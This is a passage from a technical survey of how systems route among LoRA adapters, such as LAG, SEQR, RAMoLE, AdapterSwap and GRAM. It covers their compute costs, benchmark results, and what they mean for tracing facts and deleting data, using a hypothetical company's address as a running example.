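SpectR multiplies every token's vector by a matrix from every adapter, which takes a lot of compute in a large library. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) splits the selection into two stages. LAG first scores every adapter by its main direction, as Arrow does, and keeps the best k. It then computes ‖BAx‖ for those k adapters and applies only the one with the largest value, at full strength. It repeats both stages for every token at each place that has adapters.

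Let n be the number of adapters, h the width of the model's vectors and r the rank. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, the approximate costs for n = 1,000, h = 3,072, r = 8 and k = 20 are:

| Method | Formula | Operations per token at each place |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 2nh | 6.1 million |
| SpectR | 2nhr | 49.2 million |
| LAG | 2h(n + rk) | 7.1 million |

For comparison, multiplying x by a base-model matrix with 3,072 rows and columns takes 18.9 million operations. Choosing an adapter would therefore take 2.6 times as much computation as this multiplication with SpectR, and 38 per cent as much with LAG. LAG can also save memory, because its first stage needs only one vector per adapter and the system can then load the full matrices of just the 20 finalists. If every token had the same finalists, LAG would hold about 4.1 million parameters in memory for each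 matrix that the adapters modify, against 49.2 million for SpectR. The saving shrinks as the finalists vary more between tokens.

The first stage can discard the adapter that the second would have chosen. In the LAG experiments, scores stopped improving once the first stage kept about five adapters, so keeping 20 was probably enough for those tasks.

SEQR, whose security argument came up earlier, avoids this risk by changing how the adapters train. All of them use the same matrix A, which starts with random values and stays frozen, so nobody's data affects it. Each adapter trains only its own B. Fleshman and Van Durme then write each B as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length one and R has only r rows and r columns. Multiplying by Q does not change a vector's length, so

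‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖RᵢAx‖

SEQR computes Ax once and multiplies it by each small Rᵢ. With 1,000 rank-8 adapters, this takes about 128,000 operations per token at each place where the adapters attach to the model, plus 49,000 for the shared Ax. SEQR always finds the adapter with the longest output, but it does not work with existing adapters that have different A matrices.

### One adapter for each Wikipedia article

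Fleshman and Van Durme tested LAG on KILT, a group of tasks that draw on Wikipedia, using Llama-3.2-3B as the base model. They trained one adapter on each of the 1,000 articles that the tasks cite most, using the article and several rewrites of it. They also trained five task adapters on examples that drew on other articles. At each place, LAG selected one article adapter and one task adapter and applied them together.

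The scores below are percentages of the same model's score under oracle routing, which always selects the correct article and task adapters. In entity linking, the model identifies the Wikipedia page that a marked phrase refers to. In slot filling, it completes a relation, such as a person's place of birth.

| Task | No adapters | Arrow | LAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.3 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Fact checking | 73.2 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
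| Entity linking | 29.8 | 62.6 | 89.2 |
| Slot filling | 39.4 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Question answering | 86.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 84.8 | 92.1 |

Entity linking accounts for nearly three-quarters of LAG's advantage over Arrow. On question answering, the task most like the Pellworth example, LAG only matches the model with no adapters.

That tie combines a gain and a loss. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, LAG raised the share of exact answers from 27.0 to 30.9 per cent, about a third of the possible gain, since the oracle reached 38.8. On TriviaQA, LAG lowered the share from 50.8 to 46.5 per cent. The oracle scored 50.8 there, so even the right adapters did not improve the score, perhaps because the base model could already answer many of the questions. Natural Questions is therefore the better test of stored facts.

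Much of the average improvement seems to come from the task adapters. When a keyword search selected the article adapter and no task adapter was active, the average was 62.6, about three points above the base model. The average rose to 92.2 when LAG added task adapters, and was 92.1 when LAG chose the article adapters as well. No run used task adapters alone, so the comparison does not show how much the stored articles contributed to the final score. The scores also do not show how often LAG selected the right article. Back and colleagues found no consistent advantage for LAG over Arrow or embedding search on stored documents, which is another reason not to treat 92.1 as a measure of fact retrieval.

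### Why a large activation does not prove that an adapter holds a fact

Selecting by ‖BAx‖ assumes that an adapter's output has the largest norm on text like its training text. Fleshman and Van Durme cite several studies that give this some support, in which familiar kinds of input produced larger activations. But a question can resemble an adapter's training text even if the adapter does not hold the answer.

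In Chen and colleagues' simplified model, an update also acts on prompts that resemble its training prompt. An adapter that holds the addresses of Pellworth's competitors could therefore produce a large output for "Where is Pellworth's head office?" and push the model towards a competitor's address. The output would have the same length whether it pointed towards Leeds or Derby.

Length also depends on how an adapter was trained. In the SEQR experiments on ten language tasks, one adapter had the longest average output on every dataset, including the nine it was not trained on. Fleshman and Van Durme corrected for this by measuring the mean and standard deviation of each adapter's output length on its own training data. They then subtracted that mean from each new length and divided by the standard deviation. SEQR therefore needs some data from each adapter's owner, but the owners don't have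 to pool it.

A router can score well overall without usually selecting the adapter with the largest output norm. Arrow selected that adapter for only 16 per cent of tokens, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random choice among ten adapters. It still reached 90.9 per cent of the performance of the dedicated task adapters, while SEQR reached 93.5 per cent.

A small output can matter too. If the model is almost equally likely to write "Leeds" or "Bristol", a small contribution from the notices adapter can decide the answer, while another adapter produces a much larger output that affects only grammar. An engineer who reads a log of activation lengths may then credit the wrong adapter.

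### Comparing a question with stored examples

LoRAWeaver uses the direction of an adapter's output instead of its length. D Souza and colleagues take 20 examples from each adapter's training data, run them through the base model, and average the vectors that reach each place with an adapter. They pass each average through the adapter and rescale the result to length one. This gives a prototype p for that adapter at that place. For a new question, they average its token vectors to get q and compute

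score = cosine of the angle between BAq and p

A high score means the adapter changes the question's representation in the same direction as it changes its training examples. Doubling B does not change the score, which removes the bias towards strong adapters. LoRAWeaver then mixes the three best adapters at each place.

D Souza and colleagues tested this on 48 language tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2. Ranking adapters by the length of the output instead lowered the average by 13.3 points. SpectR also uses length but selects adapters separately for each token, and it averaged 48.2 on the same tasks. The large drop may therefore come partly from measuring length on a vector averaged over the whole question. Comparing the question with examples in the base model's representation, without applying the adapters to either, gave an average of 44.5.

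D Souza and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the prototypes might infer what the training data was about, especially when each prototype comes from only a few examples. An engineer with confidential libraries should protect the prototypes as well as the adapters.

Selection also takes time. D Souza and colleagues measured about 0.006 seconds per adapter, or 0.29 seconds for all 48. At that rate, a library of 1,000 adapters would delay each answer by about six seconds unless another method narrowed the candidates first.

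Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, compare the question with tasks instead of adapters. For each task, their system, LORAUTER, tests the library's adapters on up to 200 questions with known answers and records the best adapter. To avoid running every adapter on every question, it tests all of them on a few, drops the weakest, and tests the rest on more. A sentence encoder, which turns text into a vector, represents each task by the average vector of some of its questions. When a new question arrives, LORAUTER finds the three nearest tasks and mixes their adapters, giving more weight to closer tasks.

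On the same 48 tasks and the same base model, LORAUTER reached 101.2 per cent of the dedicated adapters' performance. The figure was 88.4 per cent when Dhasade and colleagues removed the tested task and its adapter, and 85.7 per cent when they replaced the original 48 adapters with a library of 1,567 public ones. An engineer can use LORAUTER without access to the adapters' training data, but may then be using public adapters whose training origin nobody knows.

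Whether such a method is training-free depends on what counts as the router. The sentence encoder comes from LoRARetriever, an earlier system that matches questions with adapters. D Souza and colleagues class LoRARetriever as a trained router, while Dhasade and colleagues class it as training-free. Both groups agree that the encoder itself was already trained. An engineer can reuse it for a new adapter library without further training, but should check that it can distinguish the new subjects.

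LORAUTER's way of assigning adapters could help an engineer trace facts. If the test questions asked for Pellworth's address and the base model couldn't answer them without an adapter, an adapter that answered them correctly would be enough to supply the address. The engineer would have to keep all the test results, because LORAUTER records only the best adapter for each task. If the notices and contracts adapters both gave the address, the record would list only one. The early rounds of testing could also drop an adapter that held the address but failed the first few questions.

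### Searching the source documents

If the documents are still available, a search engine can select adapters by their source text. In standard retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same search but loads the documents' adapters instead of their text. For each document, the base model writes one rewrite and three question-and-answer pairs, and the system trains a rank-2 adapter on them. At inference, BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, finds three documents. The system adds up their adapters and answers the question with the combined update.

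Su and colleagues compared the two methods with the same search results. These scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Questions | Documents in the prompt | Document adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

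The adapters did better than the prompt on all four sets, and using both together worked best. But with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapters did worse than the prompt on HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions.

Some of the adapters' effect may come from learning how to answer. When Su and colleagues first trained one adapter on 600 other questions and used it as the starting point for every document, the larger model's HotpotQA score rose from 35.6 to 45.0. Every adapter then starts with the same content, so an engineer testing where a fact is stored should check that the fact does not appear in the 600 questions.

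The log for each answer lists only three documents by name. Testing which of them mattered is easier than with averaged adapters. The system adds the three updates without dividing by their number, so the engineer can remove one without changing the strength of the other two. If the answer changes, the removed adapter was necessary in that combination.

Search can struggle when a question shares few words with the document that answers it. BM25 can find the Pellworth announcement from the company's name, but may miss it when the question is about "the Bristol manufacturer that moved north". In the LAG experiments, how well search worked depended on the task. With LAG's task adapters active, putting BM25's results in the prompt gave 102.7 per cent of oracle performance on slot filling, where inputs name the entity and the relation directly, compared with 87.5 per cent for LAG's article adapters.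 In entity linking, where most of the surrounding text can be irrelevant, BM25's results gave 80.0 per cent and LAG's article adapters gave 89.2 per cent.

The system must also keep the documents, or at least an index of their words. Deleting a document means deleting its adapter and its index entry, and access rules must apply to the search as well as to the adapters. Su and colleagues' adapters also take up about 4.72 megabytes of storage per document for the larger model, so a million documents would need about 4.72 terabytes.

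### Selecting from written descriptions

A router can also choose using a short description of each adapter, such as "public notices issued by Pellworth". In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026) give the base model a list of adapter names and descriptions, and the model picks one, much as it would pick an external tool. An engineer can add an adapter by writing one more description. With a library of 30 adapters, the model made an acceptable choice on 59 of 60 questions (98.3 per cent), compared with 31.7 per cent for simple keyword matching. Some adapters covered nearly the same subject, and Shekar and Krishnan accepted any suitable one, so the result does not show that the model could identify the one adapter that holds a given fact.

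Selection worked less well when nothing in a question indicated which adapter it needed. One of Shekar and Krishnan's adapters writes queries in SPARQL, a database language. Given "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?", the system tended to use the base model alone. They consider this reasonable, because the user probably wants a name, not a database query. But questions about stored facts often lack any sign of the adapter they need. "Where is Pellworth's head office?" contains no reference to notices or contracts, and an adapter description short enough to be useful cannot list every address in the files.

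*Adaptive Minds* also has a mode for questions that need several steps. The base model can query one adapter, receive its answer, and then query another. To find the location of Pellworth's main supplier, it could query the contracts adapter for the supplier's name, Orrin Castings, and then query the supplier-directory adapter for that company's location. The log would contain each adapter's name, the question it received, and its answer. The engineer could then test each adapter's answer separately, but the base model writes the final answer and can add something that neither adapter produced.

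Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *JevSoup*, use a separate pretrained model, Jev, to choose from the descriptions. Jev returns a probability for each adapter, and the system applies the two most likely ones to the whole input. To reduce interference, JevSoup removes from the second update everything that acts on the first adapter's input directions. If the columns of Q are those directions, a and b mark the first and second adapters, and I is the identity matrix, the combined update is

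½ BₐAₐ + ½ B_bA_b (I − QQᵀ)

For an input that lies entirely in the first adapter's directions, the second adapter adds nothing. This makes it clearer which adapter acted, but it could also remove a fact. Suppose the notices adapter comes first and only the contracts adapter contains the address. A question about Pellworth may lie mostly in directions that both adapters use, and the projection would then block much of the contracts adapter's output. Both adapters also act at half strength, which may be too weak for exact details.

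Wang and colleagues tested 14 task adapters on 19,477 multiple-choice questions. With a four-billion-parameter model, JevSoup averaged 75.3 per cent across the tasks, *Adaptive Minds* 74.1 and Arrow 72.7. The base model scored 64.1. Two adapters chosen at random scored 72.4, so they gained about three-quarters as much over the base model as JevSoup did, although a random pair includes the right adapter only one time in seven. Most of the benefit therefore came from something many of the adapters shared, perhaps practice with multiple-choice questions. A benchmark like this can't show whether a router would find the one adapter that holds a particular fact, such as an address.

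### What a selection log can rule out

An adapter that was never active during an answer cannot have supplied a fact in that answer. This is the firmest conclusion an engineer can draw from a selection log, and it is more useful when it rules out more adapters.

| Method | Data it needs besides the adapters | Pretrained model it needs besides the base model | When it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, SpectR and LAG | None | None | For every token at each place |
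| SEQR | Each adapter's training data, for calibration | None | For every token at each place |
| LoRAWeaver | 20 training examples per adapter | None | Once per query at each place |
| LORAUTER | Up to 200 questions with answers per task | Sentence encoder | Once per query |
| Parametric RAG | The source documents | None | Once per query |
| JevSoup | A description of each adapter | Jev | Once per query |
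| *Adaptive Minds* | A description of each adapter | None | Once per query or per step |

With 1,000 documents, an engineer can use Parametric RAG's log to rule out 997 adapters for each answer. Token-by-token selection can leave many more to test. Suppose LAG selects an adapter at 64 places in the model for each token of a 20-token answer, and 90 per cent of these 1,280 selections are the right article's adapter. The other 128 could bring in as many as 128 other articles, any of which could have affected the street name. The engineer still knows which article each adapter was trained on.

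LoRAWeaver falls between these cases. It keeps its selections fixed for the whole answer, but it selects three adapters at each of 64 places, so its log has 192 entries and may include every adapter in a library of 48. D Souza and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when they used the same adapters at every place. On one set of science questions, separate selections scored 70 per cent and the dedicated adapter alone scored 66, a difference of only about two answers, since each task had about 50 questions.

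An engineer who wants a shorter log can add up each adapter's scores over all the question's tokens and places, then apply only the adapter with the highest total. D Souza and colleagues' result suggests that this may lower accuracy on language tasks. The loss might be smaller for stored facts, because a fact from one document usually needs only that document's adapter. The engineer can measure the loss by asking the same questions with both selection methods. Even when the log lists a single adapter, the fact may have come from the base model. SoLA's key lookup can't rule this out either.

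## Adding, removing and reweighting adapters after training

Pellworth's engineer may add an adapter to the library for a new staff handbook, or remove one when a supplier withdraws its contracts. A training-free router then needs at most a new index entry or description. A learned router may need more training, but "retraining the router" can refer to three jobs that take very different amounts of work.

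| Job | What it changes | Data it needs | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting to a changed library | The router's parameters | Examples for the new adapter, and usually for the old ones | Once per change |
| Fitting weights to a new task | A small set of weights, often one per adapter | A few examples of the task with answers | Once per task |
| Adjusting weights for a query | The router's scores or weights for that query | The query, sometimes with a store of solved examples | On every query |

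Adding, removing or reweighting adapters doesn't change the frozen adapters themselves, so the training records stay correct. Sufficiency results also stay valid if the engineer tested each adapter alone at full strength. But necessity can change. If new weights favour the contracts adapter, the notices adapter may no longer be necessary for Pellworth's address, and the engineer can only find out by testing again.

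### How a new adapter disturbs a softmax router

A softmax router has one row of parameters for each adapter, so a new adapter needs a new row. Suppose the router gives the notices, contracts and supplier-directory adapters scores of 2, 1 and 0 on a question about Pellworth's address. The engineer then adds the handbook adapter. The new weights depend on the handbook's score:

| Adapter | Score | Weight before | Weight if the handbook scores 0 | Weight if the handbook scores 3 |
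|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Supplier directory | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Handbook | 0 or 3 | None | 0.08 | 0.64 |

When an adapter is added, softmax multiplies every old weight by one minus the new adapter's weight. The old adapters keep their relative proportions, but each has less effect. At a weight of 0.24, the notices adapter may no longer produce the address, even though the adapter itself hasn't changed. Hard routing doesn't use the handbook adapter until it has the highest score, then uses only that adapter.

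Filling the new row with zeros does not avoid the problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −1, −2 and −3 for the old adapters produce the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. With the negative scores, however, the handbook adapter's score of 0 is the highest of the four and gives it a weight of 0.64.

Training only the new row on handbook questions can make matters worse, because nothing in that data lowers the handbook's score on other questions. In *MixLoRA-DSI*, Huynh, Vu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of bias in a document search system. Their model stores a collection in its weights and answers a query with the identifier of the right document. They trained it on 90 per cent of a collection of 108,000 documents and added the rest in four batches. In a simple version, they added new adapters and router rows for each batch and kept the older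 ones frozen, and the router sent most tokens to the newest adapters. For queries about the original documents, the share with the correct document in the top ten results fell from 83.0 to 48.7 per cent.

The router caused only part of this loss, because the vectors that represent document identifiers also kept changing. Huynh and colleagues added their fixes one at a time. Limiting the changes to these vectors cut average forgetting from 35.8 to 15.8 percentage points, and adding a new router cut it to 12.5. The new router compares only the directions of vectors, so a row cannot be selected just because it is longer, and an extra term in the training loss keeps new rows different from old ones.

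The full system also saves space by adding adapters only when the router classifies enough of the new text as unfamiliar. On this collection, it added adapters once, before the first batch. The other three batches changed only the shared identifier vectors. The documents in those three batches have no adapter of their own, so an engineer could not remove them by deleting an adapter.

### Refitting the router

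A safer method is to refit the router on examples for every adapter, old and new. Kunwar, Vu and colleagues (*TT-LoRA MoE*, 2025) measured how accurately such a router selects the right adapter as the library grows. They trained each adapter separately on a text classification task, using a compressed form of LoRA with about 2 per cent of the usual parameters, and then froze it. Their router reads the base model's final representation of the input and selects one adapter for the whole input. They trained it on equal numbers of examples from each task, labelled with the correct adapter.

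| Adapters in the library | Router using the base model's final representation | One-layer router without it | Two-layer router without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 99% | 46% | 36% |
| 6 | 99% | 45% | 28% |

Each new adapter adds only 4,097 parameters to the router. Kunwar and colleagues do not report training time. They trained the router for each library size, so the table shows how well a refitted router selects adapters, but not how well an existing router handles an adapter it was not trained on.

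Their results with 17 adapters are harder to interpret. The system averaged 79.0 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 79.6 per cent achieved when each task used its own adapter. But they trained and tested the router on one dataset at a time, so it could succeed by learning to select the same adapter every time. On a mixture of ten tasks, the system scored 85.9 per cent. The ten adapters averaged 89.6 per cent on their own tasks, so selection errors may have lowered the score by nearly four points, although the mixed test used smaller samples of most datasets.

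These tasks are also easy to tell apart, since a film review looks different from a pair of sentences to compare. Two adapters trained on Pellworth's contracts from different years, however, would get nearly identical questions.

Refitting the router for a small library probably takes only modest compute, since LoRA-Mixer's second training stage took under two hours. Keeping the data can be harder, because the engineer needs examples for every old adapter each time the library changes, and some owners may not allow their text to be stored or pooled for that purpose.

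Shah and Wagle (2026) write in *MoLoRA* that users can "add new capabilities by simply loading new adapters", but they don't test an adapter added after router training. Their learned router is a small two-layer network that gives each token one score per adapter. Its last layer has a fixed number of outputs, so adding a fifth adapter to their four-adapter system would require 64 new weights and a bias. The router trains with a load-balancing loss and learns to distinguish the domains of the adapters it already has. They report that it matches manual selection of the best adapter for each domain.

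Adding an adapter can leave the existing ones unchanged, and MoLoRA's other routing method needs no training. It selects an adapter by token type, such as text or image, or by customer. These labels don't identify which of several text adapters holds an address, so someone must train the router's new output or select the adapter another way.

### Routing to adapters the router has never seen

A learned router can avoid having a row for each adapter. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning*, designed one called RAMoLE for libraries to which outside contributors keep adding adapters. It first uses LoRARetriever's sentence encoder to find the few adapters whose sample training examples are most similar to the question. A second, trained component then weights those adapters in each layer. It is itself a low-rank pair of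 matrices, A_r and B_r, and scores adapter i by

score = (A_r x)ᵀ(B_rᵀBᵢAᵢx) / √r

The first factor summarizes the input, and the second summarizes the adapter's output. Softmax turns the scores into weights. Since the formula uses the adapter's output and has no parameters reserved for adapter i, it can score a new adapter immediately. The new adapter changes the others' weights only on questions for which the encoder retrieves it.

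Zhao and colleagues trained both components on 40 per cent of a library of 48 task adapters, then tested them on all 48 tasks. In a harder test, they hid each task's own adapter to see whether the others could replace it. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, own adapter hidden | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B, own adapter hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
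| Correct adapter always selected | 55.4 | Not applicable | 63.6 | Not applicable |
| RAMoLE | 51.8 | 47.7 | 59.6 | 53.7 |
| Top retrieved adapter alone | 51.2 | 43.0 | 59.0 | 48.9 |
| Top three retrieved, equal weights | 49.8 | 45.6 | 58.8 | 53.5 |

The averages show that learned weighting adds little when the right adapter is available. Applying only the top retrieved adapter lowers the average by 0.6 points and leaves the engineer one adapter to examine instead of several. The averages include adapters from the router's training, so they do not show how much accuracy drops with new ones.

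Conventional learned routers scored about 40 on the smaller model, but the comparison was unequal. Zhao and colleagues gave those routers only one adapter for each of ten task groups, because such routers do not extend easily to a changing library.

Answering questions without a supplied document is the task closest to recalling stored facts. The smaller model scored 46.0 with the task's own adapter and 45.5 without it, so its knowledge must have come mostly from the base model or from something that several adapters shared. The larger model fell from 61.0 to 56.0 without the adapter. RAMoLE's success with unseen task adapters is therefore weak evidence that it would find an unseen adapter containing a particular address.

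The encoder's first choice was the correct adapter 60.8 per cent of the time with no extra training, 63.2 per cent after training on 40 per cent of the tasks, and 74.1 per cent after training on all of them. The correct adapter was among its top three choices 79.3, 89.1 and 97.4 per cent of the time, respectively. An engineer can therefore add adapters without retraining the encoder, but first-choice accuracy may be about 11 percentage points lower than if it had been trained on all the tasks. The published timings cover answering speed but not training time for either component.

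### Fitting weights to a new task

LoraHub, an early method from 2023, adapts a fixed library of adapters to a new task by using a few solved examples to search for one coefficient per adapter. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the default is to pick 20 adapters at random and merge them with trial coefficients, looking for values that lower the error on the examples. The search needs no gradients, so the compute it uses is roughly the number of trials multiplied by the compute needed to run the examples. Zhao and colleagues do not say how long their search took.

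LoraHub scored only 10.1 in their test on the smaller model. LoraHub normally fits coefficients to one task at a time, but they pooled 20 examples from each of the 48 tasks and searched for one set of coefficients to serve all of them. The result shows the danger of using one fixed mixture for varied questions, but not how well LoraHub performs when fitted to a single task.

The same danger applies to facts. Weights based on ten solved questions about Pellworth's offices would favour the notices adapter, but the next question might be about a supplier's payment terms, which only the contracts adapter holds. A few examples can show what kind of answer a task needs, but not which document will contain the next answer. Tracing also becomes harder because up to 20 randomly chosen adapters contribute to every answer.

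In *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization*, Caccia, Ponti and colleagues (2023) asked whether routing is still useful after the adapters have been trained jointly. Their system trains a shared set of adapters on many tasks, with separate routing weights for each task and for different blocks of an adapter's parameters. For a new task, training only the routing weights gave competitive results with very few trained parameters. But they found that routing helped mostly during the multi-task training, apparently because it reduced conflicts between tasks. In one version, they discarded the router after this training, averaged the adapters and fine-tuned the average on the new task, which also worked well.

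Someone who only wants good performance on a new task can use a router during training, then drop it and average the adapters into one. This does not help trace facts, because the averaged adapter contains parts of every original. Fine-tuning the averaged adapter can also add facts from the new task's examples, so the engineer has to record those examples as part of its training data.

### Adjusting the weights for every query

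Several methods from 2025 adjust a mixture-of-experts model's routing while it is in use. R2-T2 and C3PO keep a reference set of questions that the model answered correctly. For a new question, they find similar questions in the set and use the routing that worked for those as a guide. The experts' weights do not change.

*Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) uses no reference set. It adds small adjustable vectors to the router's scores and optimises them on the text in the context, both before the model starts answering and at intervals as it answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open mixture-of-experts model, the changes fell mainly on a subset of experts, and their pattern differed between programming questions and mathematics problems.

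With these adjustments, the engineer doesn't have to refit the router in advance, but each answer takes more compute. Each step of gradient-based adjustment requires a forward pass through the text and a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Five steps on a prompt would therefore take roughly as much compute as 15 forward passes, or less if only the later layers change.

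Mathematics and programming depend heavily on skills that similar problems share. It is less clear that the same adjustments would find a stored fact. If the system optimises its prediction of the words "Where is Pellworth's head office?", it will favour adapters that predict the question well. The contracts adapter doesn't contain the new address, but it may predict the question as well as the notices adapter does. A reference set has a similar limitation, because the nearest solved question may be about another company.

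Per-query adjustment also makes an answer harder to reproduce. If the weights depend on earlier text, the notices adapter may supply the address in one conversation and the contracts adapter in another. The engineer would have to save the adjusted weights with each answer, not just a copy of the router, and use those weights when testing which adapter was necessary.

### Removing an adapter

Removing an adapter raises the weights of those that remain. If the engineer deletes the notices adapter from the original three, the weights of the contracts and directory adapters rise from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27, so both act about three times as strongly. A softmax router cannot select nothing, so questions about notices go to the other adapters, which may supply a wrong address. Adding an empty adapter that makes no change gives the router another option, provided the router learns when to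 use it. SoLA's key lookup already has an option to select no adapter.

AdapterSwap, which trains one adapter per partition of the data, uses a selection method that takes less compute and that the engineer can refit after each change. Fleshman and colleagues turn sample texts from each partition into vectors with a pretrained encoder, then use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find the directions that best separate the labelled partitions. In the smaller space defined by these directions, they fit a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters with one cluster per adapter. The system selects the adapter whose cluster best fits the query.

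Fleshman and colleagues say this refit takes little computation but give no timing. LDA calculates its directions from all the partitions together, so adding or removing one can move every query in the smaller space and change which of the old adapters some queries select. An engineer can run the selection on a fixed set of questions before and after each refit, then retest the facts whose questions now select a different adapter.

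The experiments used more than a million pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per website. The model had to predict the second half of each page from the first half. The scores are perplexities, which measure how well the model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and higher values are worse.

| Base model | Correct adapter | Selected adapter | Selected adapter, correct one barred | Adapter retrained without the pages |
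|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The selection method chose the correct adapter 69 to 81 per cent of the time. With principal component analysis, which ignores the partition labels, the figure was only 45 to 53 per cent. Averaging the two best adapters gave much worse predictions than using the best one alone. For Gemma-7B, averaging gave a perplexity of 588.

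In the last two columns, which simulate access control and deletion, the model lost most of its ability to reproduce the pages when it could not use the adapter trained on them. Retraining that one adapter after a deletion took up to 80 times less compute than retraining on all the data.

However, perplexity measures recall of wording, and a model can lose the wording but keep the fact. If two news websites reported Pellworth's move, barring one website's adapter would make its article harder to reproduce, but the other's adapter could still supply the address. The base models may also have been trained on many of these public pages. Testing whether a fact has been deleted requires asking about it directly with every remaining adapter.

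### Keeping personal routing in a separate file

Routing weights can themselves contain personal information. If a user mostly asks about contracts, a system that adapts to that user may learn to favour the contracts adapter. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) stores such preferences outside the shared router. Each user has a small directory containing a list of routing biases, a personal adapter of rank 4, and vectors that adjust the style of the answers. The base model, the shared adapters and the shared router never train on the user's data.

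The system adds the user's biases to the router's usual weights, sets any negative results to zero, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the usual weights for the notices, contracts and directory adapters are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a user's scaled biases are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. That user's weights become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the operator deletes the directory that stores the user's biases, the weights return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without retraining.

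Schneider and colleagues tested whether removing a user's directory makes the system behave as if it had never had it. They compared the word frequencies in its answers with those in stored answers from the unpersonalised system. The check passed in 82 per cent of cases on one base model and 89 per cent on the other. With a stricter threshold the pass rates were 24 and 17 per cent, and with a looser one 97 and 99 per cent. The failures do not imply that personal data remained, because both sets of answers came from the same weights, and the model samples its words at random, so two runs of an identical system also differ.

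The argument for deletion therefore rests on the design, not the pass rate, and holds only while user data stays out of the shared parts. The tests used four invented users, each with a different favourite subject, which made them easy to keep apart. A personal directory is also a convenient target for theft because it stores what the system has learned about someone in one place.

The same arrangement would suit a company library. Pellworth's engineer could keep each department's routing preferences in a separate file and leave the shared router unchanged. When a department leaves, the engineer would delete both its adapters and its file.

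### Assigning modules before training begins

If documents carry reliable labels, an operator can decide where their content goes without a learned router. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GRAM, that does this while training the base model. GRAM adds small modules to the model's feedforward layers, one for each restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, activates and trains the virology module along with the shared core. The operator can then switch off that module to withhold the subject from a user.

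A comparison of GRAM with LoRA used models of 800 million parameters, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as restricted subjects. In the LoRA version, the base model trained only on general text, and each subject then got its own adapter. When all the text was correctly labeled, the two methods did about equally well. Both came close to the performance of separate models trained without the restricted text, and both resisted attempts to restore a removed subject by brief fine-tuning.

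Turning on all four modules did not change GRAM's performance on virology, but the LoRA version got worse on every subject when all four adapters were added together. Some of that loss may come from the size of the combined update, as it did when Back and colleagues added document adapters at full strength. Roland and colleagues also point out that training on a small amount of restricted text, in a single pass, favoured LoRA in the other comparisons.

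GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the text and measured how much ability remained after switching a subject off. A score of 0.85 means the model matched an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. LoRA scored 0.85, as did separate models trained without the labelled restricted text, while GRAM scored 0.60. The other methods treated all unlabelled text as general, so the base model learned directly from restricted papers. In GRAM, unlabelled text trains the core and all the modules together. A module that has already specialised in virology may then absorb much of the information in the unlabelled virology papers, though Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

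LoRA has an advantage over GRAM when the goal is to delete a document's influence rather than limit an ability. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, restricted text also updated the shared core about half the time, so switching off the virology module leaves a core that has trained on virology papers. In the LoRA version, if the labels are complete and correct, the base model never trains on those papers, so removing the adapter removes their influence. GRAM's tests also cover broad subjects, and none checks whether one module holds one fact. Because GRAM's modules train with the base model, the method is of little use to an engineer who wants to add a staff handbook to a finished model.

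### What can remain after deletion

Deleting an adapter's file removes the weights in that file. The same text may have influenced other parts of the system.

| What remains | How the deleted text got there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Router parameters | The router trained on examples from the text | Retraining the router without them |
| Selection data | The system stored examples, averages or clusters from the text | Deleting the entries and refitting anything calculated from them |
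| Other adapters | Joint training, overlapping documents or shared training examples | Retraining each affected adapter |
| Base model | Pretraining included the text or another source of the same fact | Retraining the base model without those sources |

RAMoLE could retain traces of a deleted adapter in several of these places. It keeps an average of sample training examples for each adapter, which is easy to delete. But it also uses those samples to train its sentence encoder, and it trains the component that weights the adapters on the tasks' data. If the deleted adapter was among the 40 per cent used in training, both components may retain some information about it. If the adapter was added later, neither component trained on its data, so deleting the adapter and its stored average removes it completely from the selection system.

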